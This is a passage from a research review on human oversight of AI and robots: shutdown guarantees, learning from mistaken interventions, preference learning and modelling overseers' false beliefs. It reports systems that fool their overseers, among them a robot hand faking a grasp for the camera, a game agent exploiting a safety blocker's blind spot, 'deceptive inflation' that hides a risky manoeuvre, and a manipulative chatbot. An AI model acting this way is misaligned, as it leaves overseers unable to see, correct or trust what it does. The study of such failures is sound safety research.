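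*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a flaw, as Carey argues. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since both expect real systems to have faulty models and neither wants a system to overrule people freely today. The main question is whether a system can detect its own faults well enough to be trusted with exceptions. Carey's example of the two confused actions is a good reason to doubt that it can.

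The strongest examples of justified disobedience don't require trusting the system's judgment of hazards. Milli and colleagues say that a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Engineers could handle the child, or a toddler being driven to preschool, by restricting who can use the controls. That restriction depends on who is in the car, so it would work just as well if the car had misjudged the road.

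Another approach is to make the system more uncertain, which strengthens its incentive to defer. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and less as designers added more uncertainty. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that is too uncertain can't work out which action to propose.

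### A guarantee that allows false alarms

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what it would take to guarantee that a system does no harm on average. They proved that three conditions are enough:

- *Obedience*: the system always shuts down when the human requests it.
- *Vigilance*: she requests a shutdown whenever, given the information she has, letting the system continue would be worse on average than stopping it.
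- *Caution*: shutting the system down does no harm on average.

False alarms don't violate any of these conditions. A vigilant human may request far more shutdowns than necessary, or even stop everything. A missed hazard does violate vigilance, unless the human lacked the information to see that stopping was better. The guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who misses even a few hazards she had the information to recognize.

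The guarantee is also weak, because it ensures only that the average outcome will be no worse than zero. In the worked case, an overseer who stops every action meets this standard but gives up the 0.45 that the system would gain unsupervised. And if every needless stop causes a loss of 2, the system isn't cautious in the first place, since stopping it every time would cause an average loss of 1.9. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a car whose emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Carey and Everitt make a similar point about a system that runs an electricity network, which could be dangerous to simply switch off.

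They also examined CIRL and found conditions under which it shuts down whenever it should. The system must know the human's values and what she has observed, and she must never request an unnecessary shutdown. An overseer who is quick to stop the system can satisfy the vigilance condition but not the last condition here.

Carey and Everitt argue that a system should obey its overseer even if it understands people well enough to stop itself at the right times, because the overseer may change her mind. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she asks, but shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what she wants. If her wishes changed and she simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would go on defying her. They prove that an obedient system that keeps its overseer vigilant still leaves her no worse off than a shutdown would after her wishes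 change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant. This argument holds even if she judges hazards poorly, provided that she errs on the side of stopping.

A rule for deferring can also vary with the situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to specified circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different ones. It also drops an earlier requirement that a system not cause people to shut it down, since it may be good for a system to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Under aviation's rule after the Überlingen collision, pilots stop deferring to the controller only when an instruction conflicts with TCAS advice, which the controller can't see.

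### Letting the system decide when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let a system learn from experience when to defer. At each step, the system either acts by itself ("play") or requests supervision ("ask"). At the same time, the human either lets it proceed ("trust") or stands ready to correct it ("oversee"). The human can correct the system only if it asks and she oversees. She can then replace the action, shut the system down or let the action stand. The original off-switch game is the special case in which she always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the system down.

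Under their main theorem, if the system benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the human can't be worse off as a result. The theorem assumes that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. It also assumes that the human doesn't benefit merely from being asked. Both assumptions hold if the system and the human receive identical rewards, but the theorem then shows little more than that whatever benefits the system also benefits the human.

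In Overman and Bayati's experiment, the two players, an agent and a human overseer, received identical rewards. The simulated agent had learned the quickest route across a grid of 15 by 15 squares, and the experimenters then declared a quarter of the open squares forbidden. Each forbidden move reduced both players' reward by 50, each request for supervision by 0.1, and each act of oversight by 0.05. The human corrected the agent by replacing its move with a random safe one. Over 10,000 rounds of training, both players learned to concentrate supervision near the forbidden squares, and violations fell to zero. The agent still reached its goal, but by a longer route.

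The "human" in this experiment was also a learning program, and the penalties came from a correct list of the forbidden squares, so neither player could be wrong for long about where the danger was. The theorem that the best joint policy is safe likewise assumes that people can correctly identify unsafe actions. The players would have no reason to supervise a dangerous action that people left off the list, and they would accept losses to avoid a harmless one that people included by mistake. Overman and Bayati argue that a novice programmer who can't judge an agent's code can still enforce a simple rule, such as not deleting important files. That is plausible for some rules, but enforcing a rule against driving into danger requires a judgement that overseers often get wrong.

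The game also lets the system control whether the human can intervene. If it plays while she oversees, the original action goes ahead, so the driver at the queue could brake only if the car was already in doubt. This saves her effort when the system has learned where the dangers are, but it offers no protection against a danger the system hasn't recognised, because the system won't ask.

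## What does a system learn from mistaken interventions?

The penalties in Overman and Bayati's grid came from a correct list of forbidden squares. Engineers who train a real car or robot seldom have such a list, so they often use the overseer's interventions instead. When a safety driver brakes needlessly for a queue, the moment is logged as dangerous. Engineers may then train a classifier on many such entries and use it to block late braking, or they may penalise late braking directly. Either way, the car starts to brake earlier. Overseers then judge the new behaviour, and their interventions become the next training data.

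As training data, the log of 10,000 situations from the earlier example would contain mistakes, because 199 of the 244 actions labelled dangerous were safe and 5 of the 9,756 labelled safe were hazards. Engineers usually test a classifier on labels they held back from training. A classifier that copies the overseer perfectly would score 100%, although it repeats all 204 of her mistakes. A flawless hazard detector would score only 98.0% and would appear to miss 82% of the dangers. A classifier that never blocks anything would score 97.6%.

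Whether a classifier learns an overseer's mistakes depends on their pattern. Suppose they are scattered, so that she brakes in 2% of safe scenes and 90% of hazardous ones, whatever kind of scene it is. With enough data, the classifier will estimate these percentages, and if it blocks whenever the estimate exceeds 50%, it will make no mistakes. But if her mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of scene, the classifier will learn them. For example, if she needlessly brakes at each of 199 approaches to a queue and overlooks each of five cables hanging across the road, it will learn both habits.

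| Overseer's errors | Classifier blocks when its estimate exceeds | Hazards blocked (of 50) | Safe actions blocked (of 9,950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Scattered | 1% | 50 | 9,950 |
| Concentrated | 50% | 45 | 199 |
| Concentrated | 1% | 45 | 199 |

The classifier in the top row is always right, but it scores 98.0% on the held-out labels because nobody can predict the overseer's slips. In the bottom two rows, it scores 100%. A near-perfect score shows that the overseer was consistent, but she may have been consistently wrong. If the cut-off is lowered to avoid misses, even rare, random false alarms can make the classifier block everything, as the second row shows.

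### Training a network to block

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the founding experiment on this kind of training. A person watches an agent learn a video game by trial and error. At each step the agent proposes an action. If the person considers it catastrophic, she substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. The program stores each proposed action with the state of the game and a label for whether she blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to predict her decisions and replaces her for the rest of training.

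Saunders and Sastry did the overseeing themselves, for 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down. They set the Blocker's cut-off to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms as a result. The cut-off can start very low, so that the Blocker stops many safe actions, and then be raised until the agent can learn the game.

The experiments used one kind of catastrophe in each of three games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that were heavily penalized but not blocked from carrying out the action kept causing catastrophes, in Pong because the network repeatedly lost what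 it had learned about them.

The experiment hardly tested what happens when the overseer is wrong. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, so whatever she sincerely blocks is a catastrophe by definition. In the games, they fixed the forbidden outcomes beforehand, which made errors possible, but they chose outcomes that were easy to recognise. The overseer could see when the paddle was near the bottom of the screen and prevent the catastrophe by moving it up at the last moment, which required no skill at the game.

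One episode shows what a few mistaken labels can do. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then gets to repeat the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not stop it, presumably because its training data contained nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues then went through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They describe no comparison with a Blocker retrained on the uncorrected labels, so retraining itself may account for some of the improvement.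 Still, two attentive researchers, watching for hazards they had chosen themselves, made enough labeling mistakes to affect the Blocker's performance.

They found some of the mistaken labels by looking for frames where the Blocker's prediction differed from the overseer's label. This works for slips, because the Blocker has learned what the overseer usually does. It wouldn't find the driver's error at the queue, because a Blocker trained on the driver's decisions would make the same error.

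Rare hazards make the labels worse. The time a person must spend labelling is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, labelling took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if catastrophes had been that rare from the start, labelling would have taken 110 days. They present this as a problem of time, but rarer catastrophes also make an overseer's blocks less reliable. The overseer in the earlier example catches 90% of hazards and stops 2% of safe actions. At one catastrophe in 166 observations, about 21% of the actions she blocks are real catastrophes. At one in 100,000, she would catch 108 of the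 120 catastrophes but also block about 240,000 safe actions, so only about one block in 2,200 would stop a real catastrophe.

### Mistakes that prevent their own correction

The Blocker's interventions, like the overseer's, leave no record of what would have happened otherwise, so nothing shows that a label is false. The Blocker can also be used on other systems, which is an advantage when the labels are right but would spread any false ones. Saunders and colleagues found that their Pong Blocker worked equally well on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

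In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) extended the scheme to prevent catastrophes several steps away. Their system uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict where its next actions will lead, and intervenes if the Blocker predicts a catastrophe at any step. They acknowledge that an overseer brakes because of subjective feelings rather than a model of how the vehicle moves. Adding the learned model improves the forecast of the vehicle's position, but the overseer's feelings still determine which positions the system treats as dangerous.

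Two features of this design could make a false label harder to correct. The system receives a penalty that grows with the Blocker's estimate of danger, so it learns to avoid blocked situations and anything resembling them. It also earns a bonus for exploring unfamiliar territory, but the bonus shrinks as that estimate rises. If the Blocker estimates the danger at 90%, the bonus can fall by nine tenths. This is sensible near a real hazard, but near a falsely labelled one it removes most of the incentive to explore. Xu and colleagues train several copies of the Blocker to measure its uncertainty, but copies trained on the same false labels are likely to agree.

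Suppose a car learns to avoid everything its overseer blocked in the 10,000 situations and otherwise behaves as before. Her next log will contain no interventions and the same five accidents. A company could easily mistake the drop from 244 interventions to zero for progress, but only 45 of those changes made the car safer, and the rest made it needlessly cautious. With so little to do, the overseer may also start to react later.

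### Learning from late takeovers

An overseer's reaction time affects what a system learns from her even when she is right to step in. In imitation learning, a system learns by copying a person's actions. In one common version, HG-DAgger, the person takes control whenever she sees fit, and the system copies her actions from that point. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the overseer waits until just before it would crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path. They suggest that people become slower to step in as they begin to trust a system to recover from minor mistakes.

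In one test, researchers trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of data with different delays. It failed about three times as often after training with long delays as after training with short ones. A program served as the expert, so the delay was the main difference between the datasets.

An alternative method, EIL, treats the moments just before a takeover as bad and the rest as good. In simulated motorway driving with human experts, where a run ended if the car crashed or left the road, cars trained with EIL failed on every run, and those trained with HG-DAgger failed on 85%. The experts for the EIL cars had often stepped in late, and the method had classed some of the early mistakes as good driving.

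Zhu and colleagues reduced this failure rate to 34% by asking the experts how late each takeover had been. They assume that an expert adds up the system's errors over a recent window and steps in when the total exceeds her tolerance, which is higher when she is distracted. The learning program then searches for a cost function that rates the stretches before takeovers as worse than comparable stretches without one. When they replaced the experts' reports with a rough guess at the delay, the failure rate rose to 58%.

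The method relies on the experts knowing in hindsight how late they were, and on their acting optimally once in control. It also assumes that the system made a mistake before every takeover. Experts could choose from four ratings, ranging from a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown, to a crash. There was no rating for a system that had done nothing wrong. If a driver takes over needlessly, the program will still treat something in the preceding seconds as an error. A one-off false alarm may do little harm, because the same actions will also appear in stretches without a takeover. But if she takes over at every queue, late braking will never appear without a takeover, so the program is more likely to learn that it is an error.

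Zhu and colleagues also let the system drive unsupervised and automatically gave each crash the most severe rating, which cut failures from 50% to 34%. In a simulator, such crashes can reveal hazards that overseers missed, but not needless takeovers. On a real road, engineers can't let vehicles crash to collect this data.

### Learning from silence

An overseer who doesn't intervene also provides information. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that her restraint shows that the robot's actions were good enough. They model the probability that she intervenes as

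Φ(value of her own action − value of what she expects the robot to do − c),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability and c is the effort of taking over. The learning program works backwards from when she intervened, when she didn't, and what she did, to a policy that would make sense of all three.

With this method, a robot arm learned to fit a block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while other imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten participants, people took over in 30% to 40% of the robot's time steps, and the model predicted their interventions better than a plain neural network did.

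In the 10,000 situations, the overseer's decisions not to intervene are far more reliable than her interventions. But a method that learns from those decisions treats each of the five hazards she missed as a case where she approved of what the system did. HG-DAgger would ignore these misses because it learns only from what she does after taking over.

The formula compares the driver's action with what she expects the robot to do, so her interventions make sense only given her beliefs. Suppose that for the driver at the queue, stopping now is worth 0, the car's own plan is worth +1, driving on without braking is worth −10, and the effort of taking over subtracts 2. She believes that the car will drive on, so the formula gives a probability of braking of Φ(8), which is almost certain. Had she known the plan, the probability would have been Φ(−3), or about 1 in 740. If a program assumes she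 knew the plan, her braking will be very improbable under its model, and the easiest explanation will be that the plan was bad.

MILE estimates the overseer's expectations along with the policy, which might let it detect some false expectations. But Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation that the method assumes people have an accurate mental model of the robot, and they leave the effect of inaccurate models to future research. In their tests, each participant first watched the robot make three attempts, which gave them a fair chance of forming an accurate model.

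### What people do when they take over

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) compared such assumptions with the behaviour of eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. To judge the interventions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how far the robot was from its goal at every moment.

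The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. The study's procedure may partly explain this, since participants were to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or not getting anywhere. Either way, they were responding to a stall, so an engineer would be mistaken to read their takeovers as signs of danger. A robot may also pause for a good reason, such as lining up its grip, and look stuck to someone who doesn't know its plan.

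A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the takeovers in data the researchers had set aside, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. An older type of model, in which people react to a single bad action, did worse on both measures, at 45% and 11%. Both models leave much of what makes a person step in unexplained.

The corrections were often poor. After a typical corrective action, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to reach its goal as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times when people demonstrated the task from the beginning. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, so the least successful participant did little better than chance. Controlling an arm by hand is awkward, so some of these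 actions may have been good ideas carried out badly. The estimates also depend on the reference policies being right.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat an intervention as a suggestion. Their learning program adds a bonus to the person's actions, which encourages the robot to try them. A separate estimate, based only on task success, keeps the bonus from raising the value the robot gives to the mistakes made before the intervention. As interventions become rarer, the bonus fades and the robot relies on task success alone. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with this method and in none with the best competing method.

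This method assumes the least about the overseer, because a needless or clumsy correction wastes some time and the robot can then discover a better way. But it can do so only because the program measures success independently of her. It is easy to check whether a bottle is in a pocket, but much harder to check whether a car would have hit the queue, and a robot that learned about danger by ignoring warnings and observing the results would cause the accidents that oversight is meant to prevent. A record of completed tasks also doesn't show when a robot took a risk that happened to turn out well.

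### Rewards based on appearances

Where no such measure exists, engineers can build one from people's judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program finds a reward function that explains the choices, the agent learns to maximise it, and the person judges new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

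In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and the reward function reflected their preferences, so the hand could earn the reward this way without anyone programming it to mislead people. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

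Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the general case in which evaluators see only part of a situation. Let G be the true value of what happened in a clip. The evaluator instead judges the clip by G_obs, the average value of the things that might have happened given what she saw. The further one clip's G_obs is above another's, the more often she prefers the first. With unlimited data, a program built on the false assumption that she saw everything will learn G_obs (up to a constant) and train the system to maximise that instead of G.

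They define two kinds of error. Overestimation is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and underestimation is the reverse. An overestimate resembles a miss, because the evaluator approves of something worse than she thinks, and an underestimate resembles a false alarm. For any policy, averaging over everything it does,

average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation.

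Unless the truly best policy also looks best, switching from it to the one that does raises average G_obs and can't raise average G. Average G_obs minus average G therefore grows, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy raises both overestimation and average G_obs, and *overjustification* when a policy lowers underestimation at the expense of average G.

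Here is how both might arise if someone rates a car's drives from a forward-facing camera. The values are invented.

| What the car does | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes late and gently for a queue | 10 | 4 |
| Brakes early for the queue | 8 | 8 |
| Changes lane, narrowly missing a cyclist outside the picture | 3 | 9 |

Late braking is best but looks like a failure to detect the queue. If the car can choose only between the first two, training will teach it to brake early. This is overjustification, because the car gives up 2 points of real value to reassure the evaluator. If it can also change lane, training will favour that, and the evaluator will be pleased with the most dangerous of the three. This is deceptive inflation. (It also meets the definition of overjustification, since the original underestimate of 6 disappears while the true value falls.)

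Removing an underestimate isn't bad in itself. If the car could show its braking plan without making anyone worse off, the evaluator would have a more accurate picture. Deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive.

The result is purely mathematical and describes a policy trained perfectly on unlimited data. Real training falls short of that, so a real policy might not find the lane change. The analysis also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values who knows that her view is partial and is otherwise competent to judge. Evaluators who are tired or don't realise what they can't see would add further errors.

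The same incentive exists wherever training penalises interventions. A system can avoid a penalty equally well by removing the hazard, hiding it, or giving up a safe action that alarms people. The Road Runner agent had a similar opportunity, although by then a neural network, the Blocker, was judging it. The agent earned points for dying and found a place where the Blocker failed to detect this. Agents try so many variations during training that they are likely to come across blind spots, even ones that are rare in ordinary behaviour.

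### Errors that more overseers won't remove

Engineers often collect more judgements to compensate for human mistakes. If five overseers watch the same 10,000 situations, each with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will leave about one false alarm and probably no misses. But if all five brake at the same 199 queues and overlook the same five cables, the vote will correct none of the 204 errors.

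For numerical judgements, such as the time left before a collision, the average of n people's estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the error that they share and σ is the typical size of their individual errors. If everyone tends to be a second early and individuals also vary by about a second, one person's typical error is 1.4 seconds. With 100 people it falls to 1.005 seconds, and it can never fall below 1.

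How well an error averages out depends on its source:

- A slip, such as pressing the button a moment late, averages out over many judgements by the same person.
- A personal habit, such as a fear of motorcycles, appears in all of that person's judgements, but it averages out if other people have different habits.
- An error due to something that everyone has in common, such as a camera that doesn't show the cyclist or an employer's instruction to take over if in doubt, doesn't average out at all.

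Differences in caution are a partial exception. Averaging over timid and bold overseers gives a classifier with an intermediate threshold for intervening, but that threshold isn't necessarily right for the harm from each kind of error and the base rate of hazards.

Drivers mostly share the errors most relevant to the queue, so ten thousand more drivers would supply more examples of the same mistakes. Any driver who can't see the car's plan has the same ambiguous view for the first 0.9 seconds, and the students who judged approaching cars on a monitor largely ignored acceleration as a group.

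Some methods try to infer what people meant to do from what they did. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that each demonstrated action is the intended one plus some error. Their program considers actions close to each demonstration and looks for the simplest policy that would explain them all. In their example, a robot learned to hit an air-hockey puck every time although its human teachers sometimes missed. The method suits people who know what to do but do it imperfectly. But the driver at the queue did exactly what she intended, so the simplest explanation of many such stops is that the car should brake early.

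Sagheb and Losey also point out that learning only the most common behaviour fails when most examples are not expert. They studied demonstrations, but the same problem applies to interventions. Most interventions in the 10,000 situations were needless, so a program that looked for what they usually have in common would mainly learn what makes people nervous.

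## Can a system correct for its overseer's false beliefs?

The drivers who brake needlessly for the queue want to avoid a crash, but they are wrong about what the car will do. A program that could separate the wish from the mistake might learn to avoid crashes without learning to brake early. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes doing this by attaching feedback to what the overseer believed had happened instead of what did happen. If the people who approved of the robot hand thought it was holding the ball, their approval shows that they value a real grasp, and engineers can then reward that.

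### What happened and what she believed

Lang and Forré assume that an overseer judges an event by its features, such as whether there was a collision. Three lists of numbers describe her judgement. The true feature vector λ gives the degree to which each feature was present, the believed vector ε gives the degree to which she thinks it was present, and R gives the value she places on each feature. The true return of the event is

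G = ⟨λ, R⟩ = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

The overseer's feedback is the judged return, ⟨ε, R⟩, which applies the same values to what she believes. The earlier analysis of partly informed evaluators, also led by Lang, described a belief as a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré consider it more realistic to assume that people think in terms of features.

Suppose a car passes a cyclist closely without touching him. The overseer values a collision at −100 and a close pass at −1. From where she sits, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the car hit him.

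| | Collision (−100) | Close pass (−1) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (λ) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| What she believes (ε) | 0.6 | 1 | −61 |

A naive learner treats the overseer as having seen what happened, so it assigns a close pass a value of −61. If it has learned the value of a collision from other events, it will now choose one collision over two close passes.

A learner that knows ε has an equation instead:

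0.6 × (value of a collision) + (value of a close pass) = −61.

The true values, −100 for a collision and −1 for a close pass, fit the overseer's first judgement. So do −50 and −31, and so do 0 and −61, which would mean that she doesn't mind collisions at all. One judgement therefore can't determine both values. But if she sees a second pass clearly, knows that there was no contact and judges it −1, then the value of a close pass is −1, and the first judgement gives −60 ÷ 0.6 = −100 for a collision.

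Nobody in this example has seen a collision, but the overseer falsely believed that she had. The program learned from that belief how bad she thinks a collision would be. A false alarm can therefore be useful evidence about her values if the program knows that the alarm was false.

### Ambiguity, completeness and covering

Lang and Forré call whatever the feedback leaves undecided the *ambiguity*. After the first pass, the program could raise the value of a collision by 5 and lower that of a close pass by 3 without changing the predicted judgement, since 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0. Let **E** be the rule that turns values into judged returns and **Λ** the rule that turns values into true returns. Then

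ambiguity = **Λ**(ker **E** ∩ V),

where ker **E** contains every change in values that alters no judgement, and V contains the values that engineers consider possible. In words, the ambiguity is every change in the true returns that the overseer's feedback could not reveal.

A belief model is *complete* if the ambiguity is zero. This is guaranteed when every true feature vector that can occur is a weighted sum of believed vectors. The two passes supply the believed vectors (0.6, 1) and (0, 1), whose weighted sums give any pair of numbers. Prior knowledge can also remove the ambiguity by shrinking V. If engineers already know that the overseer considers a collision 100 times as bad as a close pass, the first judgement is enough, because 61 times the value of a close pass must then equal −61.

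Misses are harder to correct than false alarms. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. Her ratings therefore don't show whether she likes or dislikes vulnerabilities. Rating a fifth piece, in which she does notice a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity, even though she still misreads the earlier one. For a system to correct an overseer's misses, she therefore has to believe at least sometimes that each kind of harm is present. It also matters how finely she divides harms. If she regards hitting a cable and hitting a cyclist as the same kind of collision, her fears about cyclists also show what she thinks of hitting cables, including cables she never notices.

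All this assumes that engineers know which features the overseer uses, which they don't. Their model can stand in for hers if it *covers* hers. For any values R that she might hold, there must be values R̂ in their model that give the same true returns and the same judgements:

⟨λ̂, R̂⟩ = ⟨λ, R⟩ for every event, and ⟨ε̂, R̂⟩ = ⟨ε, R⟩ for every observation.

If the covering model is also complete, any values that reproduce her feedback will give the true returns. For example, a model that treats passing on the left and passing on the right as separate features covers hers, because it can give both the same value. But if both passes in the example were on the left, the program can't determine the value of passing on the right until she judges such a pass or engineers assume that the side doesn't matter.

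A model can also fit any feedback and still be useless. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" would reproduce any feedback, but engineers would already need to know the true returns to specify how much goodness each event contained.

### From theory to practice

To build a covering model, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. One copy of the model would receive the full record of an event and supply λ̂. Another would receive only what the overseer saw and supply ε̂. Engineers would find the weights that best predict the overseer's ratings from ε̂, then apply them to λ̂. At the queue, the second copy would receive only the view through the windscreen, while the first would also receive the car's braking plan. The weights would link the overseer's low rating to the crash she expected. Since the full record shows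 no crash, late braking would get a good score.

Correcting for an overseer's false beliefs is simplest when she lacks information. It is harder when she has the information but misreads it, like the students who ignored a car's braking on a monitor. A capable model would notice the braking, so engineers would have to make it overlook what people overlook. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because an instruction that changes what a model writes may not change its internal representations.

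Lang and Forré's paper contains theorems and worked examples but no experiments. Its guarantees require an exact covering model, values that add up feature by feature, and a system that can tell what really happened. The paper leaves open how badly the method fails when the belief model is only roughly right. Lang and Forré propose starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the experimenters know, and comparing the method with ordinary training in which the program reads the full record while the evaluator's view is obstructed. The nearest experimental evidence comes from older work on inferring people's beliefs from their actions.

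### Inferring a mistaken idea of the vehicle

Methods that infer what a person wants from her actions usually assume that she knows how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed instead that she acts on her own beliefs about it, even if those beliefs are wrong. In their model, she chooses action *a* in situation *s* with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the value that *a* would have if the vehicle she controls responded as she expects. Engineers give her tasks whose goals they know, and a program searches for the expectations that make her actions most probable.

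To infer a person's false beliefs from her actions, a system needs to observe her on more than one task. If she always heads for the same target, she could be doing anything she does because she thinks every button leads there. In simulations on a 7-by-7 grid, some users were wrong about which direction each button moved them, and the program inferred their beliefs more accurately as the number of targets increased. Another simulated user steered an object as if it had no inertia, and the program identified that error correctly.

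Reddy and colleagues also tested whether knowing a user's false beliefs helps a program learn what the user wants. A standard method failed when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded once the program had first learned those beliefs from tasks with known goals. Trying to learn goals and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People played as if gravity were weaker than it was and often crashed. The program compared versions of the game's physics and found that their actions made more sense in a slower game. At each key press, it used this finding to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then fired the thrusters that would take it there. Players landed successfully more often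 and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the players may not have held them. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but has slow reactions would also look as if she were playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too demanding. The difference matters for oversight because better information would help a driver with a false belief but do little for one with slow reactions. The players were also steering the craft rather than supervising it.

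In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) modelled a supervisor who watches several robots and has an inaccurate idea of how they move. That idea determines her "safe set", the states she considers safe, and she intervenes whenever a robot leaves it, whether or not the robot is in danger. The researchers learned this set and used it to govern the robots' behaviour. In a user study, this produced significantly fewer false alarms than an ordinary safety controller (p = 0.0328).

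This approach is sensible when a supervisor's attention is scarce, but it accommodates her false belief instead of correcting for it. A car built this way would brake early for the queue, just like the car that learned from needless interventions. But its engineers would know why, and could remove the early braking if supervisors' beliefs became more accurate.

### Changing what the overseer sees

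A system with a model of someone's false beliefs could also try to correct them. In Reddy, Levine and Dragan's *Assisted Perception* (2020), a program alters what a person sees to make her beliefs more accurate. It predicts what she would conclude from each possible display, then picks the display that brings her beliefs closest to its own. Twelve people tried it on four tasks.

In a driving game, the picture alternated between a quarter-second of live images and a quarter-second freeze. Players could tell there was a delay but steered as if there were none. When the program replaced the frozen images with a prediction of the current scene, players stayed on the road much better (p < 0.001). A predicted image could help a remote supervisor in the same way, by showing her where the car is now.

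Reddy and colleagues tested a program that assisted people playing a version of Lunar Lander, without knowing beforehand what errors they would make. It inferred from their play that they underestimated how far the craft was leaning, so it exaggerated an on-screen tilt indicator by a different amount for each player. The craft then stayed more level (p < 0.05). Practice may account for part of the improvement, because the program had to learn from unassisted play first and the assisted rounds therefore always came second. The researchers think practice is unlikely to explain much of it, because performance improved sharply when the assistance began.

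In the other two tasks, the program guided people through a simulated, building-like grid by mentioning only landmarks they knew, and helped them recognise handwritten digits from a few rows of pixels. The advantage in the digit task was small, with people right 74.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the program revealed rows at random.

The method has a serious drawback for oversight because it moves the person's beliefs towards the program's, which helps only if the program is right. If a child steps into the road during the delay, the predicted image will show an empty road, because the program receives the same delayed images as the supervisor. A car that has failed to detect the queue would likewise choose the display most likely to convince its driver that the road is clear. She would raise fewer false alarms, but she could no longer catch the car's mistakes.

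### Beliefs and values fit the same behaviour

When a person opens a cupboard that doesn't contain a cup, she may falsely believe that it does, or she may be looking for something else. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of how well AI models understand people, includes puzzles in which the right answer about a person's goal depends on what she believes. Researchers often simplify the problem by fixing either the goal or the belief. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs jointly from actions, then assumes that the person knows her surroundings perfectly, which leaves no false beliefs to infer.

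The driver's braking has the same ambiguity. It makes equal sense if she puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 20 and considers failing to brake for a real hazard at least 19 times as bad as a needless stop, or if she puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and considers that failure at least 999 times as bad.

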